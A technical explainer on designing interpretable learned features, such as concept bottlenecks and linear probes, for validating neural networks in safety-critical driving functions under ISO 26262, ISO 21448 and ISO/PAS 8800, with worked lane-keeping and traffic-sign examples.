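# Designing learned features that are easier to validate in safety-critical driving functions

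## Learned features and what validating them requires

A learned feature is a quantity that a neural network computes internally from its input and uses to produce its output. The network is a chain of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights and passes on the results. During training, an algorithm changes the weights until the final outputs match labelled examples, but nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers represent. Neural networks now perform driving functions such as recognising signs, keeping the lane or planning a path, and the manufacturer has to argue that they do so safely. That argument is easier to make when the output depends on quantities that an engineer can name and measure, such as the shape of a sign, the distance to the lane centre or the speed of the car ahead. Several lines of research try to make networks use such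 quantities, or at least to find out whether they do.

### What a test score leaves open

The usual evidence for a trained network is its accuracy on images held back from training. Suppose a classifier has to tell 30 km/h signs from 80 km/h signs, and in the recordings every 30 sign stands in front of houses and every 80 sign in front of fields. A network can get a perfect score by detecting houses or fields and ignoring the digits. If the test images come from the same drives as the training images, this network will score 100% on them, just as one that reads the digits would. The engineer may not discover the difference until the network misclassifies a 30 sign beside a field.

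More test images help, but even a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels consists of 6,912 numbers, and no collection of photographs comes near to covering their combinations. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), of the automotive supplier Continental, sorted the failures specific to neural networks into three groups: oversensitivity to small input changes, a wrong internal representation or logic, and poor generalisation from unrepresentative training data. They argued that a safety argument therefore needs evidence of a sensible internal structure in addition to thorough testing and robustness checks. A network that classifies speed signs, for example, must be able to detect digits and tell them apart.

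What counts as "sensible" here depends on expert judgement, which is a weakness. An expert can require a feature that the task does not need, and a network that computes all the right features can still combine them badly. But evidence about internal structure would reveal the flaw in the houses-and-fields network, unlike a test score from the same drives.

### The vocabulary of checking

A concept is a property that people can name and label in the input, such as "triangular" or "vehicle ahead". In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) represent a concept as a variable that equals 1 if the concept is present in the image and 0 otherwise, so anyone with labelled images can score a network's answer. Learned features have no such labels. A concept may correspond to a single number inside the network, to a combination of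 many numbers, or to nothing in the network.

The latent state is the list of internal numbers in which a network summarises its input. To find out whether that list contains a known quantity, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to read the quantity from the internal values while the network stays frozen. In the linear form that Schwalbe and Schels describe, the probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from a layer's output $h$ and classifies a concept as present when the result is positive. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the plane that separates layer outputs with the concept from those without it. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer's output contains the information. Testing whether the network uses that information for its decision requires a separate measurement, such as how strongly the final output changes when the layer's output shifts along $w$.

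Verification means showing that a component meets a stated requirement, by proof or by test. Validation means showing that the function, as specified and built, is safe and fit for its intended use. A lane detector can pass verification against a 0.2 m accuracy requirement while the lane-keeping function fails validation because that requirement was wrong.

A runtime monitor runs in the vehicle and raises a warning when a stated condition fails. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, places such monitors at the network's input, internal state or output. A monitor can check more when the network's quantities are named. For example, if a network reports both heads and persons, engineers can test the rule that anything it marks as a head must also belong to a person. With unnamed quantities, they can do little more than flag unusual values.

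All such evidence holds for particular conditions. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers design a function. Costa de Araujo and colleagues point to two public standards, ASAM OpenODD and BSI PAS 1883, that list the elements of a domain description: scenery, road types, weather, lighting and objects. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by this evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a tree diagram whose nodes stand for goals, strategies, solutions (the evidence), assumptions and context.

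### Three standards, all under revision

Three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, set the terms for a learned component in a production car.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It requires a hazard analysis, measures against random hardware failures and systematic failures, and a safety case, but it assumes that the intended function is safe. A camera network that runs without a fault on healthy hardware but fails to detect a cyclist at dusk has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense.

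ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or performance of a system that works as built. According to the standard, these hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning. Costa de Araujo and colleagues interpret it as requiring engineers to argue that a learned component's insufficient outputs will not lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour.

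The third document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses for material that is not yet a full standard. It tailors or extends the other two documents for components that use AI. It provides a causal model of how insufficiencies arise, from which engineers derive safety requirements, and principles for a project-specific assurance argument. Its introduction states that detailed process or product requirements are not possible because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so manufacturers cannot simply work through a list of approved network designs. ISO's August 2024 draft lists "Verifying feature selection" and "Interpretable latent features" among training measures, but in an informative annex, which offers guidance without obligation. The published edition keeps an informative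 annex on architectural and development measures.

In October 2026 all three are under revision:

- **ISO 26262.** The 2018 edition still applies. In the third edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, the part on software, has reached the enquiry stage, at which ISO's members comment on a draft and vote. The register entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, dates the opening of its ballot to 14 October 2026. Publication dates are guesses. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed AI among the topics for the new edition and expected no release before 2027. The consultancy Omnex (2026) gave the second quarter of 2028, but on a timetable that put the draft ballot at the end of 2027, about a year later than the registers now show.
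- **ISO 21448.** ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025 and has since registered a second edition as a project.
- **ISO/PAS 8800.** ISO lists the December 2024 edition as due for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* for definitions and concepts and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* for general requirements, which later parts can refine for machine learning. Work on two companion reports began in June 2026, according to the German standards body: DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

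### The semantic gap

Insufficient specification, one of the hazards in ISO 21448, especially affects learned components. Costa de Araujo and colleagues define the semantic gap as the difference between the implicit intentions behind a system's functionality and the explicit, concrete specification that engineers use to build it. For lane keeping, the intention might be "steer as a careful driver would". The specification is often a set of recorded images with a steering angle for each, plus a permitted average error, which together leave out much of what a careful driver knows.

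Following earlier work by Burton and colleagues, they trace the gap to two causes: the required function is hard to describe, and engineers understand little of what happens inside the network. Their abstract also uses the same term for the difference between the specified behaviour and what the network has learned. It helps to separate the two uses, since a better specification does not correct a network that has learned something else, and a network that engineers fully understand may still implement a poor specification.

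Named features help with both problems. Engineers can write requirements in terms of them and then measure whether the trained network meets them. Formal verification depends on named features even more. As Schwalbe and Schels note, it needs a formal language for the network's inputs and outputs, and the words of that language have to be concepts. A solver can check the rule "trajectories keep a safe distance from obstacles" only if something in the system represents an obstacle and a distance, because nobody knows how to write that rule in terms of raw pixels.

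### A worked example: lane keeping

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A lane-keeping function steers according to two features, the lateral offset $y$ (metres from the lane centre) and the heading error $\theta$ (the angle in radians between the car's direction and the lane's):

$$\delta = 0.1\,y + 0.5\,\theta$$

Here $\delta$ is the size, in radians, of the steering correction the car applies back towards the lane centre. Suppose the safety analysis permits a steering error of at most 0.03 rad, about 1.7 degrees.

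If a network maps pixels straight to a steering angle, this is a single requirement over every image in the operational design domain. It is a hard one. Engineers can only sample the images, and when a sample fails, the wrong angle alone does not reveal why. Now let the network output estimates $\hat y$ and $\hat\theta$, and let the fixed formula do the rest. If the offset estimate is wrong by at most 0.2 m and the heading estimate by at most 0.02 rad, then

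$$|\hat\delta - \delta| \le 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 \text{ rad}.$$

Two measurable requirements now replace the single hard one. Engineers can drive a test car with precise positioning equipment along a surveyed road and compare each estimate with its true value. They do not need to road-test the formula, because the inequality holds for all values of $y$ and $\theta$. If a test fails, they can tell whether the offset or the heading estimate was wrong.

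The bound depends on the premise that the offset error stays below 0.2 m, which a thousand kilometres of test driving supports but does not prove for the next image. The two requirements are also stricter than the original. For example, an offset error of +0.3 m and a heading error of −0.06 rad both break their limits but cancel exactly in the steering.

The features also make a runtime monitor possible. The vehicle can compare the sideways drift predicted from the heading estimate with the change in the offset estimate. At 20 m/s, a steady heading error of 0.02 rad carries the car 0.4 m sideways in one second. Permitted errors alone can produce a disagreement of up to 0.8 m over that second (0.2 m from each of the two offset readings and 0.4 m from the heading). If the true heading was steady, a larger disagreement means that at least one estimate was outside its tolerance.

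If a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane, a car that is centred and aligned will drive into it even with perfect estimates and zero steering error, because neither feature represents an obstacle. The bound still holds, since it covers only the steering error relative to the formula. Choosing the features is itself a form of specification, so the semantic gap returns there, although a reviewer can at least read a list of two features and object to it.

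### Ways of getting such features, and what to ask of them

The most direct way is to force the decision through the named quantities, as the lane-keeping formula does. The network computes them first and passes only those quantities to the next stage. If they are concepts, the layer that holds them is called a concept bottleneck. Road quantities that a controller can use directly, such as the offset, are called affordances. An engineer who inspects the named quantities sees everything the decision depends on, unless their numerical values carry extra information, a problem known as leakage.

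A milder option is to supervise the features alongside the task. The network also outputs, say, the distance to the car ahead, and training penalises errors in that output as well as in the steering. The steering can still use other information, so an accurate distance estimate does not show that the steering depends on it.

Engineers can also build physical equations into the model. For example, they can reserve one internal number for position and another for speed, and fix the update so that position changes by speed multiplied by elapsed time. This relation holds whatever the training data contain, but engineers still have to measure whether the number reserved for speed matches the car's actual speed.

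Finally, researchers can leave training unchanged and use probes or related tools to look for features in the trained network. This cannot lower accuracy, because the network does not change, but the search may find nothing usable.

In every case, the fair way to judge how constraining a network affects its accuracy is to compare it with an unconstrained network trained on the same data for the same task. For steering and planning, the kind of test also matters. An open-loop test scores outputs on recorded data, while a closed-loop test lets the outputs control a real or simulated vehicle, so small errors can accumulate.

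Research papers often establish only that a check is possible, not that anyone has run it. According to Schwalbe, a method counts as a source of evidence only if it measures, in theory, what the argument needs, people know that it works, and the engineers have applied it correctly. A steering network with a named offset output makes the 0.03 rad argument possible, but the safety case lacks its evidence until someone measures the offset error on the roads where the car will drive.

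## A traffic-sign classifier that must name a sign's attributes first

Traffic signs are about the easiest case for named features, because people designed them from a small set of colours, shapes, digits and symbols. Costa de Araujo and colleagues used signs to test the strictest option, in which the network must name a sign's attributes before it can classify the sign. Their example is a construction zone assistant for motorways that hands control back to the driver when its camera network recognises a roadwork sign. Recall, the share of real roadwork signs that the network finds, matters most here because a false alarm only causes an unnecessary handover, while a missed sign means the car drives into the construction zone without one.

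### How a concept bottleneck works

The design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each named concept, and a label predictor $f$ turns those numbers alone into the answer, $f(g(x))$. An engineer can give almost any network this form by resizing one layer to $k$ numbers and penalising wrong concept predictions during training. Every training image then needs concept labels as well as a class label.

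Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images, and $f$ separately learns to predict classes from the true concept labels. Sequential training starts with the same $g$ but trains $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

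where $L_Y$ penalises a wrong class $y$, $L_{C_j}$ penalises a wrong value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer.

The bottlenecks' effect on accuracy depended on the task. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the independent, sequential and joint bottlenecks misclassified 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% of the test images, compared with 17.5% for an unconstrained network. On knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, the sequential and joint bottlenecks were slightly better than the unconstrained network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 compared with 0.441 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Training for the concepts also worked better than looking for them afterwards. Linear probes on the unconstrained bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong,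 while the bottlenecks got 3.4% or less wrong.

A bottleneck also lets someone overwrite a predicted concept with its true value and run $f$ again, which Koh and colleagues call intervention. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Nobody will correct concepts by hand in a moving car, but engineers can intervene offline, for instance to check whether the network would have classified a misread sign correctly if it had recognised the sign's shape.

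In the sequential and joint classifiers, $f$ receives a graded score for each concept, called a soft concept. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained sequentially, but they made the concepts hard by rounding each probability to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 before passing it to $f$. They did this to prevent leakage, but it probably reduced accuracy.

### Requirements for a roadwork sign

Their data came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. They defined 43 concepts (the match with the number of classes is a coincidence) in five groups:

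- main colour: blue, red, white or yellow
- border colour: red or white
- shape: round, square, triangular or octagonal
- number: the digits on the sign
- symbol: pictures and markings such as a construction site, ice or diagonal stripes

The researchers assigned concepts to each class rather than labelling individual photographs. Every photograph of a roadwork sign therefore has the same four concepts set to 1 (white, red border, triangular, construction site) and the other 39 set to 0, even if mud covers the symbol.

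The starting requirement, SR1, is that the function shall detect roadwork signs. For an ordinary network, Costa de Araujo and colleagues refine it into two measurable requirements. Recall for the roadwork class must be at least a threshold $\theta$ (SR1.1), and so must precision, the share of roadwork reports that are correct (SR1.2). The bottleneck allows four more requirements, under which the network must reach a given recall on images of roadwork signs for the white main colour (SR1.3), the red border (SR1.4), the triangular shape (SR1.5) and the construction-site symbol (SR1.6). The study sets no value for $\theta$.

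Whoever does set it should know that the four concept requirements are weaker together than they look one by one. Suppose each recall is 99%. Among 1,000 roadwork images, the network may then miss each concept on 10 images, and in the worst case those are 40 different images. The guaranteed share with all four concepts right is only

$$1 - 4 \times 0.01 = 0.96.$$

If the misses all fall on the same images, the share is 99%, but the four requirements do not ensure this. To guarantee a 99% share, each concept would need a recall of 99.75%. The requirements also do not limit how often the network reports concepts that should be absent. A network could meet all four while reporting "round" as well as "triangular" on every roadwork sign. SR1.1 is therefore still needed, and the concept requirements mainly help to locate the fault when SR1.1 is not met.

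### What the bottleneck cost

For comparison, Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier using the same image network as the concept predictor. They trained each model 50 times from different random starting values and tested it on held-out photographs. Precision and recall in the table are averages over the 43 classes.

| | Bottleneck, average | Ordinary network, average | Bottleneck, best | Ordinary network, best |
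|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

Accuracy fell by 1.72 percentage points, which raised the error rate from 0.94% to 2.66%. On a test set of 12,630 images, that means roughly 336 errors instead of 119, or about 2.8 times as many. Recall fell further than accuracy. Since the recall figure gives rare signs the same weight as common ones, performance probably fell most on rare signs.

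The gap narrows from 1.72 to 1.40 percentage points in the best runs, which the study takes as a sign that it can shrink. The relative gap grows, however, with the best bottleneck making about four times as many errors as the best ordinary network (1.85% against 0.45%). On roadwork signs alone, the bottleneck's recall was about 2 percentage points lower on average, although the best bottleneck missed only one sign.

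### Right labels from wrong concepts

In return, every mistake comes with a list of predicted concepts. Costa de Araujo and colleagues sorted the test images by whether the label was right and whether all 43 concepts were right:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

The paper treats the zero as a sign of what it calls internal coherence, because whenever the network got the concepts right, it also got the class right. But each class has its own combination of concepts, so $f$ only has to learn a lookup table with 43 rows. The zero shows that it did, but is no evidence about how $g$ arrived at the concepts. A $g$ that first recognised the class from any cues at all, and then output the matching row of the table, would produce the same zero, and its "triangular" output would have nothing to do with triangles.

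The more important cases are the 57 images, out of 342 with a concept error, that still got the right label. In one of them, the network classified an "end of 80 km/h limit" sign correctly while predicting a red border that the sign does not have. The study calls such cases particularly worrying because the concepts no longer explain the answer. The cause may be harmless if $f$ is just picking the closest valid combination of concepts. But sequential training also exposes $f$ to the recurring errors of $g$. If $g$ often predicts a red border on this sign, $f$ can learn that the impossible combination of a red border and diagonal stripes means "end of 80".

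With hard concepts, an engineer could test how $f$ responds to every possible error in a single concept. Each of the 43 valid combinations has 43 neighbours that differ from it in one concept, so the engineer could run $f$ on all 1,849 single-error inputs in moments and see which errors it corrects. No comparable test exists for a network that goes from pixels to labels.

### Rules on predicted concepts

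The bottleneck also gives a runtime monitor something to check. Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose five rules: the network must report one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, at most three digits and at most three symbols. Applied to the four misread signs that the study illustrates, the rules give these results:

| Sign in the photograph | Concepts reported | Concepts wrong | Label given | Rules broken |
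|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | none | 3 | no entry | main colour, shape |
| Beware of ice or snow | blue, round, arrow to bottom right | 7 | keep right | none |
| End of 80 km/h limit | white, red border, round, 0, 8, diagonal stripes | 1 | end of 80 km/h limit (correct) | none |
| Roadwork | white, red border, triangular | 1 | yield | none |

The rules catch the priority-road error, where shadow and an obstruction left the network with no concepts. They miss the other wrong labels, including the one that matters for the construction zone assistant. A roadwork sign without its symbol has exactly the same concepts as a yield sign, so the monitor does not flag the error. Four examples are too few to establish a detection rate, and the study does not report one for the 285 wrong labels.

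Adding the concept "points downwards" would help here, because a yield sign stands on its tip and a roadwork sign on its base. The two signs would then differ in two concepts, and a roadwork sign that lost its symbol would become an upright triangle with nothing in it, which matches none of the 43 classes. A stricter rule, that the reported concepts must match some class exactly, would flag it. That rule would also have raised an alarm on all 57 images that got the right label from wrong concepts. Their concept combinations must have been invalid, since $f$ evidently gives every valid combination its own class. These images make up about 0.5% of the correct answers, which is perhaps tolerable if the alarm only makes the system wait for the next camera frame.

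The study also proposes measuring a failure's severity by its Hamming distance, the number of concepts that differ from the correct list, but its own examples don't support this. The missed roadwork sign has a distance of 1, the smallest possible for an error, while the ice sign in a badly degraded photograph has a distance of 7. An engineer who ranked failures by distance would put the missed roadwork sign last, even though it is the dangerous one. The distance is still useful for finding strange images in a dataset.

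### Leakage

Rounding the concepts leads to more errors, but it removes class information that can be hidden in soft concept values. Suppose a bottleneck has the single concept "triangular" and the network must tell roadwork signs from yield signs, which are both triangular. With a hard concept, $f$ receives a 1 for either sign and can only guess. With a soft concept, $g$ may output 0.99 for roadwork signs and 0.95 for yield signs. Concept accuracy is 100%, since both numbers round to 1, and $f$ can separate the classes perfectly with a threshold of 0.97. The engineer reads "triangular: 0.99" as high confidence about the sign's shape and doesn't see that the second decimal place encodes its class.

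*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. Here $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ is the network's version of it, and $Y$ is the class. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, $I(C_i; Y)$ is zero because both signs are triangular, while $I(\hat C_i; Y)$ is as large as it can be.

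Joint training rewards a network for passing extra information through its concept outputs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. For the tenth concept, a label predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80. The joint model, which was supposed to pass on only its estimate of that concept, had an error of 0.44, almost as good as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. The independently trained model had an error of 0.79, about the same as the predictor given the true value.

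Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on the two concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values cannot help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A label predictor trained afterwards on the network's two concept probabilities was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability for "is a 4", for example, reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs between digits.

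Rounding would turn nearly all of those probabilities into zeros and destroy the information they carry, but it does not prevent leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about simple images. Costa de Araujo and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that binarising avoids the leakage, particularly as their $f$ learned from predicted concepts and could exploit patterns in the errors.

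Ordinary test scores do not reveal leakage. In the bird experiments in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ named the right species for 82.1% of the images but got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1% of them. This would not be apparent from an average concept score, because even with 97% accuracy on each of 112 concepts, few images would be free of mistakes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage does not directly affect a model's performance and can therefore be hard to detect. It proposes ranking the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, then checking, starting from the weakest, whether the learned values predict the class better than the true values do. Any advantage counts as leakage. In *Measuring Leakage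 in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead used information theory to build a measure of leakage, though they validated it mostly on synthetic data.

Such scores need careful interpretation, because a low score can mean that the model does not use its concepts to make the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the leakage from concept to task for four designs, each trained once. A plain bottleneck scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a whole vector to recover accuracy, scored 0.098, consistent with the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

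### What the remedies cost

Independent training removes most of the incentive for leakage, but in Koh and colleagues' bird classification experiments it had an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Hard concepts reduced accuracy less in Havasi and colleagues' experiments, with 79.5% of species classified correctly, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model, while the share of images with every attribute correct rose from 47.9% to 68.0%.

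Havasi and colleagues then had the network predict the concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions as additional input, so that it could learn which combinations are impossible. This autoregressive version reached 81.7% on species and 81.4% on complete attribute lists. By their approximate timings, it took five times as long to train as a soft model, which a manufacturer could easily accommodate.

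Another remedy is to add unnamed concepts for whatever the named ones omit. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) of the car-parts supplier Aisin reduced the bird error from 19.9% to 17.7% this way, nearly the level of the unconstrained network. But 144 of the 256 numbers in their layer had no name, so an engineer can no longer list what the decision depends on, which was the bottleneck's purpose. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts such bypasses as a direct route for leakage and notes that accuracy can fall substantially when the label predictor does not have them. The side channel of Havasi and colleagues is a compromise, since users can average out its unnamed concepts at prediction time and fall back to the accuracy that the named ones support.

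Forcing the concepts to be statistically uncorrelated works less well. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest using concept whitening, which does this inside the network, to improve their black-box concept predictor. Mahinpei and colleagues had already tested concept whitening on digits and found that they could still predict each concept from the dimensions assigned to the others.

### Concepts that always appear together

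The data also create a problem that rounding does not fix. In the German benchmark, the only octagonal signs are stop signs, which all carry the word "stop". A network that detects the word and ignores the outline will therefore score 100% on "octagonal", and no photograph in the benchmark can distinguish it from a network that detects the shape.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, examined this on the same sign dataset, also with 43 concepts. The natural test for a pair of concepts is to compare accuracy on images that contain both or neither with accuracy on images that contain only one. Only 18 of the 903 pairs had the images needed for this test. For the most strongly correlated of the 18, the digits 1 and 2, they also edited images to erase a digit. Erasing the 1 hardly changed the network's output for either digit,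 while erasing the 2 changed both outputs. The results varied a good deal between training runs, and in some runs neither digit seemed to matter, so those networks may have relied on something else.

The result was clearer in generated scenes of simple solids. When a torus and an icosphere (a sphere made of triangles) always appeared together in training, the network recognised the torus in 99.5% of uncorrelated test scenes and the icosphere in 43.1%. It had apparently learned one shape and used it to predict the other. With the full training set, recognition worsened only at correlations of about 0.9 and above. With less data, it worsened at lower correlations.

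The construction-site symbol occurs on only one kind of sign, so the label for the concept "construction site" is 1 exactly when the class is "roadwork". This undermines requirement SR1.6, which on this dataset measures the recall of a second roadwork detector. A network can satisfy it without using the symbol. The other three concepts are less vulnerable because many signs share them. Koh and colleagues showed the benefit of sharing by pasting birds onto backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in testing. The unconstrained network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. They attribute the difference to attributes that several species share and that therefore appear against many backgrounds in training. The construction-site symbol lacks this benefit.

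The study lists concept correlation among the threats to its validity. Heidemann and colleagues tried training a separate network for each concept and giving extra weight to images that contain only one of a correlated pair, with promising first results. But 43 concepts would require 43 networks, and there are no images with only one of "octagonal" and "stop". Someone would have to produce them, for example by editing the word out of photographs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed parts of an image that should be irrelevant to a concept. They found that the predictions of many concept models changed, sometimes even when there was no shortcut in the training data. A similar test is easy to run on signs by masking, because the border and the symbol are in known places. Blanking out the symbol should not change the prediction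 for "red border".

### The safety case with concepts in it

Costa de Araujo and colleagues fit their classifier into Burton and Herd's general safety argument, whose top goal is to show that the learned component meets its safety requirements in a defined context. They claim it contributes to four subordinate goals: the list of concepts makes the specification more complete, the readable layer and its rules support the design, the concept requirements help demonstrate performance, and those rules also detect failures in operation.

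The contribution to the specification is the most solid, since someone reviewing the 43 signs and their attributes could notice that "points downwards" is missing. The concept requirements become strong evidence only with tests on edited or masked images, because the dataset cannot separate most pairs of concepts. The operational claim is the weakest, because the rules do not flag the one missed roadwork sign that the study shows.

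### Whether the accuracy had to fall

Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the gap to the information that hard concepts discard and to their own limited tuning of the model. Better starting values, image preparation, concepts or training might narrow it. The researchers acknowledge that their result contradicts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that accuracy and interpretability do not generally trade off and that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

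One classifier with little tuning is weak evidence against Rudin's general claim, which the X-ray results of Koh and colleagues support. In the study's table of concepts and labels, all 285 wrong labels followed wrong concepts, and the correct concepts always sufficed to identify the sign. This suggests that the concept list was complete enough and that the lost accuracy came from predicting the concepts and rounding them. The priority-road photograph illustrates how. An ordinary classifier chooses the most likely of 43 classes even when the evidence for all of them is poor. In the bottleneck, each concept had to pass 0.5 by itself, none did, and $f$ had to predict the sign from an empty list. Adding unnamed concepts is therefore probably the wrong remedy for signs, and predicting the concepts in sequence, as Havasi and colleagues did, looks like the better one to try. Until someone does,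 a manufacturer using this classifier would be accepting nearly three times as many errors in exchange for better diagnosis of each one.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues are more doubtful about whether the method extends beyond signs. A sign's official design supplies the concepts, but a pedestrian may be a child behind a parked car or a person under an umbrella, and the features that make up a pedestrian are subtle and hard to list, let alone label consistently in thousands of images. They conclude that the approach needs a systematic way to define and annotate concepts before it can be used for such tasks. Concept layers for steering will have the same problem, because no regulation lists the attributes of a situation that calls for a left turn.

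## Finding and enforcing concepts inside trained perception networks

A concept bottleneck has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help an engineer assess a pedestrian detector that is already trained. Schwalbe and Schels proposed starting from the trained network. Engineers would find the concepts it already represents, add them as extra outputs, and retrain only if the network breaks a rule about them. Schwalbe and Schmid (2019) had sketched the idea earlier in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*. They expected it to let engineers write requirements that mention concepts and divide the network into simpler parts.

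### Reading a concept from a layer

The method uses the linear probe $w \cdot h + b$. Schwalbe and Schels call its weight vector $w$ the concept embedding. *FastCAV* (2025) calls it the concept activation vector, the other common name, and describes it as the direction in the layer's output that corresponds to the concept.

Once probes supply concepts as extra outputs, engineers choose the concepts and relations that matter for the task, for instance from the vocabulary of a synthetic scene generator. They define a formal language from these and write rules in it. A rule can come from physics ("pedestrians usually don't fly"), a hierarchy (a head usually belongs to a pedestrian) or a performance requirement, such as equal detection for all clothing colours. A solver then tries to verify the rules. If a rule fails, the engineers enforce it by retraining the network on the counterexamples,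 with an added penalty for breaking the rule.

Even a successful proof covers only the probe's output, not what is actually on the road. If the "head" probe misses a head, the rule "a head belongs to a pedestrian" holds trivially, whatever the pedestrian detector outputs.

Engineers could also use the same outputs to decide where to split the network. If one layer of a speed-sign classifier represents digits, the part before it reads digits and the part after it converts them into a speed limit. Schwalbe and Schels suggest deleting connections with small weights, cutting the network at such a layer, retraining the pieces where necessary and assessing each one separately. The deletion matters because the layer also passes on values unrelated to digits. As long as the second part receives those values, testing the digit outputs doesn't cover its whole input. Removing all the unrelated values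 would create a concept bottleneck, with the same risk to accuracy.

### The digit experiment

Schwalbe and Schels tested only the first step, finding the concepts. They trained a classifier on 48-by-48-pixel images from 15 classes of the German traffic-sign benchmark, and it reached 98.2% accuracy. The concepts were the digits on five kinds of speed-limit sign.

The classifier's convolutional layers output a coarse grid over the image, with a list of numbers at each position. An earlier method, Net2Vec, applies its probe to one grid position at a time, which was too narrow for digits because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same. Schwalbe and Schels therefore used a window three positions wide and four high in the third convolutional block, and trained the probe to recognise when the window was centred on the digit.

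They scored the result by set intersection over union, which compares the area a probe marks with the area the concept really covers, added up over all test images:

$$\text{set IoU} = \frac{\text{sum of the overlaps}}{\text{sum of the combined areas}}$$

Suppose a digit covers 100 pixels in one image and the probe marks 100 pixels, 80 of them correct, so the overlap is 80 and the combined area is 120. In a second image, the digit covers 20 pixels and the probe marks 20, 5 of them correct, so the overlap is 5 and the combined area is 35. The set IoU is $(80+5)/(120+35) = 0.55$. Averaging the two images' scores would give 0.40, because the small digit would count as much as the large one.

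For the digit 3, the score depended heavily on the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and on whether the probe's weights were pretrained. In pretraining, the probe learned to classify whether single windows contained a 3. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Loss | Pretrained weights | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
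| Set IoU itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

If the marked and true areas are equally large, they overlap by about 64% at a score of 0.473 and about 49% at 0.325. The probe finds roughly the right place, which is encouraging for such a small network. But a low score can result from a badly trained probe rather than a missing concept, as with the 0.094.

For every loss function that converged, Schwalbe and Schels could set more than half of the probe's weights to zero without lowering the score, which sometimes rose. The probe can therefore detect the digit from a fraction of the layer's activations. Splitting the network would require half of the classifier's own connections to be dispensable, which this result does not show.

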